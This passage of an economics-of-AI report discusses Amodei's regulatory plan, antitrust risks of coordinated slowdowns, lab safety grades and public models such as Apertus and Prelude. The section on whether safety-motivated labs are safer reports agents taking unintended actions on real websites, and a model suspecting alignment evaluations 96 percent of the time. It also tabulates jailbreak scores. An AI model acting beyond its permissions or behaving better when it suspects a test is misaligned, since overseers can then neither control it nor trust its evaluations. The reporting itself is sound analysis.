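The plan in Amodei's November essay would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast labs could use AI to improve AI, and let the government block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trent (2026) had made a similar charge against the September proposal in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat."

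Some parts of the plan would protect large labs more than other parts would. Testing and audits have fixed costs, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can bear more easily than a newcomer. But a limit on the most capable models applies first to the labs that build them, and it could give labs that are behind time to catch up. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law block most stricter state laws or shield compliant companies from lawsuits, and a company seeking easy rules for itself would want both protections.

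Labs that slow down together risk being accused of collusion. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

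Agreements to restrict output are suspect under antitrust law because they can raise sellers' profits at buyers' expense. If the two profit-seeking spring owners agreed to cut their combined daily sales from 60,000 bottles to 45,000, their joint profit would rise from $18,000 to $20,250, while buyers' gains would fall from $18,000 to about $10,100. Labs that agreed to delay their models might also save money at their customers' expense. A slowdown could therefore serve both safety and profit, so a lab's willingness to join one is weak evidence of its welfare weight.

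Felstead argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, including agreements to pause when models cross a danger threshold, and proposes legal protections for such agreements and clearer guidance from regulators. Without these, a safety-motivated lab may find it legally easier to slow down alone, although it would lose more of its lead and achieve less than it would under an agreement.

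### Are safety-motivated labs safer?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades are consistent with a modest benefit from a safety mission, but published policies count toward them, and labs that emphasize safety are more likely to write such policies. Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary public company, also scored nearly as well as the top two.

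Incidents in 2026 reflect less well on the labs. *Fortune* counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Amodei considers the incidents at Anthropic less severe than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Incident counts are a poor way to rank labs, because a lab that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will seem to have more incidents.

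Embedded evaluators could eventually make the comparison fairer, since METR now has access to both companies. METR would need similar access to labs without a safety mission before it could show whether the mission makes a difference.

Testing the labs' AI models directly has become harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would in ordinary use, so passing such a test would be weak evidence that Anthropic's caution had produced a safer model.

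## State-backed and public-option AI

A government that doesn't trust private labs to serve the public can enter the market itself. Several governments now fund AI projects, but few of these compete with the leading labs the way a public firm competes with private ones in mixed-oligopoly models.

### What makes the state a competitor

"Public AI" can mean a model that a public body builds, state-funded computing capacity, a state's shares in a private developer, or a service the state offers to users.

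The state chooses a price and a quality, as the public firm does in mixed-oligopoly models, only when it sells an AI service. When a public body builds an AI model and gives it away, other organizations run it and decide what to charge. The state then acts more like a public lab that publishes its results, which lowers other sellers' costs.

Public computing capacity competes with cloud companies, not with AI labs. It works like a subsidy for the labs and researchers given access, so its effect on a race depends on what those users want to achieve.

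In the models, a state's shares in a developer matter only if they change the company's objective. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, was an early investor in the AI company Mistral, but a small stake doesn't by itself make Mistral put more weight on welfare. A state fund that wants financial returns may even prefer less competition if it has invested in rival companies, because their combined profits are higher when they compete less fiercely. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, invested in both OpenAI and xAI in 2024.

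### Public models and public computers in late 2026

Switzerland has one of the most developed public models, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center, CSCS, released it in September 2025 and followed with version 1.5 in July 2026. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the initiative behind the model received more than 10 million hours of processor time from CSCS and money from the board that oversees the universities.

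According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the main training run of the larger version took about 6 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. That much computing would occupy all of the center's 10,752 GPUs for about 23 days.

Apertus is much more open than most models called open. Many companies publish only a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can download and run it. The Apertus team also publishes the training data and code. It left out of that data websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages.

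By September 2026, users had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a weak measure of use, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 organizations that had deployed it.

The EU's OpenEuroLLM consortium is at an earlier stage. It has a budget of about €37 million, including about €21 million from the EU, and released its first model on December 3, 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a fully open, text-only model trained on 1,024 GPUs of a public supercomputer in Italy. The model has about an eighth as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. It can continue a text but can't yet follow instructions, so it has no ordinary users.

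Singapore has mostly adapted other developers' models instead of training its own from scratch. In 2023, its government committed S$70 million to a program that includes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Versions of SEA-LION build on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and one builds on Apertus.

The largest European plan is for computing capacity. In July 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories," which are very large computing centers. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to combine more than €10 billion of public money with €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion had been committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up*.

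California is planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its 2025 AI safety law called for a plan by January 1, 2027, but did not fund any computers.

### Is a public model a close substitute?

Advocates of a public option expect it to discipline private prices. For that to happen, buyers must see it as a realistic alternative.

The best test so far comes from Liip, a Swiss digital agency that runs two versions of a chatbot for questions about the city of Zurich, one using Apertus and the other a commercial model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares them after both models were upgraded in July, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest in its OpenAI family, as the commercial model. The table shows the share of answers that Liip's automatic scoring rated as good.

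| Questions | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| All questions from users (287 and 216 answers) | 59% | 87% |
| 25 user questions put to both | 76% | 92% |
| 20 test questions put to both | 75% | 95% |

The comparison is unfair to Apertus in some ways. Liip gave it half as much source text, and it used a different search system, which sometimes found outdated documents. Apertus did better when both versions got the same questions, so part of the gap in the first row may come from differences in what people asked.

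Liip supplied less text because Apertus cost about four times as much as Luna for the same amount of text. Even a buyer who considered the two models equally good would save money by switching to Apertus only if Luna's price rose more than about fourfold. The Swiss state did not set the Apertus price Liip used, which came from Infomaniak, a private hosting company. Liip also thinks a version of Apertus between the two existing sizes would offer better value.

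Some customers prefer Apertus. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents, many of them sensitive, without sending them to a commercial provider. Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, told Ibrahim that it often chooses Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. These customers care about confidentiality and languages more than price, so losing them gives OpenAI little reason to lower its prices for everyone else.

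CSCS (2026) announced a service that lets Swiss academics use Apertus 1.5, and Public AI offers the model through a public chat website (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Free public access would not necessarily lower private prices. A private seller might even raise its price if the public service had too little capacity, as in Mekonnen's model.

### Separating public models from private open ones

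Private companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are often better than the public ones. Ibrahim reports that the larger Apertus remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, finds that Prelude beats other fully open models on German tests, including the smaller Apertus, but trails Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. On tests in many languages, Prelude and Qwen score about the same. The OpenEuroLLM consortium produced these figures itself and did not specifically check whether the German test questions had appeared in its training data.

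Suppose a business would pay up to $10 for a task done by a closed model, $7 if a private open-weight model did it and $5 if a public open-weight model did. Hosting companies charge $1 to run either open model, so the business gains $6 from using the private one or $4 from using the public one. To win the business, the closed model's owner must offer it a gain of at least $6, which means charging no more than $4.

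| Alternatives to the closed model | Highest price the closed model can charge |
|---|---|
| None | $10 |
| Public model | $6 |
| Private open-weight model | $4 |
| Both | $4 |

The public model doesn't affect the price while the better private one is available. But companies can stop releasing open models whenever it suits them, and the public model would then keep the price from rising above $6. A government might reasonably pay for a public model as insurance against this, although it is worth less as insurance if it falls further behind.

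Open models from private companies can push prices down. In May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model and charged very little to use it. Later that month, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free. Openness may not fully explain these cuts, since DeepSeek had also found a cheaper way to run its model and other Chinese companies were competing for customers. Price cuts on this scale have not followed the release of any public model.

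A public model could also change how private labs behave. Apertus shows that developers can train a useful model while publishing their data and respecting website owners' wishes. But the EU's AI Act already requires commercial developers to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If they became more careful with data, the law would more likely be the reason than competition from Apertus.

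### Access, independence and accountability

Supporters of Apertus defend it on grounds other than keeping private firms' prices down. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organizations something trustworthy to build on. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that the project gives students a rare chance to work on a modern model.

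The evidence for wider access is fairly good. The Apertus team trained its model on text in more than 1,800 languages, including some that commercial labs have little reason to serve. *Lia Rumantscha*, a trade magazine article, reports that Apertus now translates much better into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. An organization that promotes the language says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

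Independence is harder to achieve. A foreign supplier cannot withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, but training the next one usually requires foreign technology. CSCS's computer uses Nvidia chips, and Stan notes that the gigafactories will also depend on American chips. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

Publishing a public model's data and code lets outsiders check it more thoroughly than they can check a closed one. But the documentation of open projects is not always clear. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the Apertus project's summary of its training data 87 percent for overall transparency, but only 48 percent for the clarity of the general information in it.

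### Cost, delay and political control

Critics argue that a public model will always lag behind. An engineer at Artificialy estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Some of the gap comes from its data rules, which exclude material that commercial developers use. More public money might narrow the gap, but the leading labs spend far more. At July exchange rates, the hoped-for €30 billion from the gigafactory program is about 4 percent of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic has committed to computing power.

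Apertus shows little sign of driving out private firms. Infomaniak sells access to it, and Artificialy builds products with it. Proton, a Swiss company with its own AI assistant, shares feedback from consenting users, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Apertus may be displacing other public research instead. Ibrahim reports that it uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and that the project acknowledges some debate over this.

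A government could also influence what its model tells people about politics. The Apertus team trained its model to handle controversial topics according to a published charter based on Swiss constitutional values. Publishing the charter makes a biased rule easier to spot, but it does not stop a future government from writing one. People who disliked a new rule could keep using the old version of the model, which they couldn't do if the state offered only an online service.

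### What the projects say about safety

Public ownership has not made these models consistently safer than private ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first version of Apertus on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B preview | EU-funded project | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.1 |
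| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 41.6 |

The Apertus team also tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons or produce medical disinformation, and found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release. It warned that the model could still produce toxic or false text, and said organizations should test it extensively themselves before using it.

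The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* lists further safety tests, including one of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The initiative released the model before the technical report with the detailed results. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude has not been aligned or safety-filtered, never refuses a request, and should not be used as a chatbot without further work.

These warnings are mostly about misuse and mistakes rather than loss of control over a powerful AI system. That is understandable for models of this size. Training the first large version of Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of a more powerful open model would face a harder problem, because they could not recall it if they later found a danger. The Apertus team already advises users to download updated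 weights every six months to reflect requests to delete personal data, but it cannot make them do so.

### When a national project adds a racer

A state that considers only its own citizens' welfare may start a project that a state considering everyone's welfare would reject. Suppose a project would bring a country's citizens $10 billion in benefits but add a risk of catastrophe with an expected worldwide harm of $100 billion. If the harm fell evenly on everyone, the EU, with about 5.5 percent of the world's people, would count $5.5 billion of it and go ahead. Switzerland would count only about $0.1 billion. A government that considered everyone's welfare would go ahead only if foreigners gained at least $90 billion.

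A government also has more reason to compete aggressively when private firms' profits go abroad, as in the models of foreign rivals. This applies to Switzerland, since most AI profits go to other countries. Apertus isn't only for the Swiss, because its developers let people in any country use and adapt it, but CSCS's free service is for the Swiss academic community.

Apertus and Prelude probably add little to the race because they are well behind the leading models. That gap keeps them from lowering prices, but it also limits the danger they add, since anyone who wanted to misuse an open model could already download a more capable one from a private company.

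The gigafactories could matter more. The EU wants them to support the most advanced AI development, and *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the EU aims to close the gap with the United States and China. If the companies that use them are ordinary profit maximizers, the program will subsidize more competitors in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public project could make a race safer, but the project they studied was a cautious developer competing at the frontier. Apertus is cautious about data but far from the frontier. The gigafactories would provide more computing power without requiring anyone to slow down.
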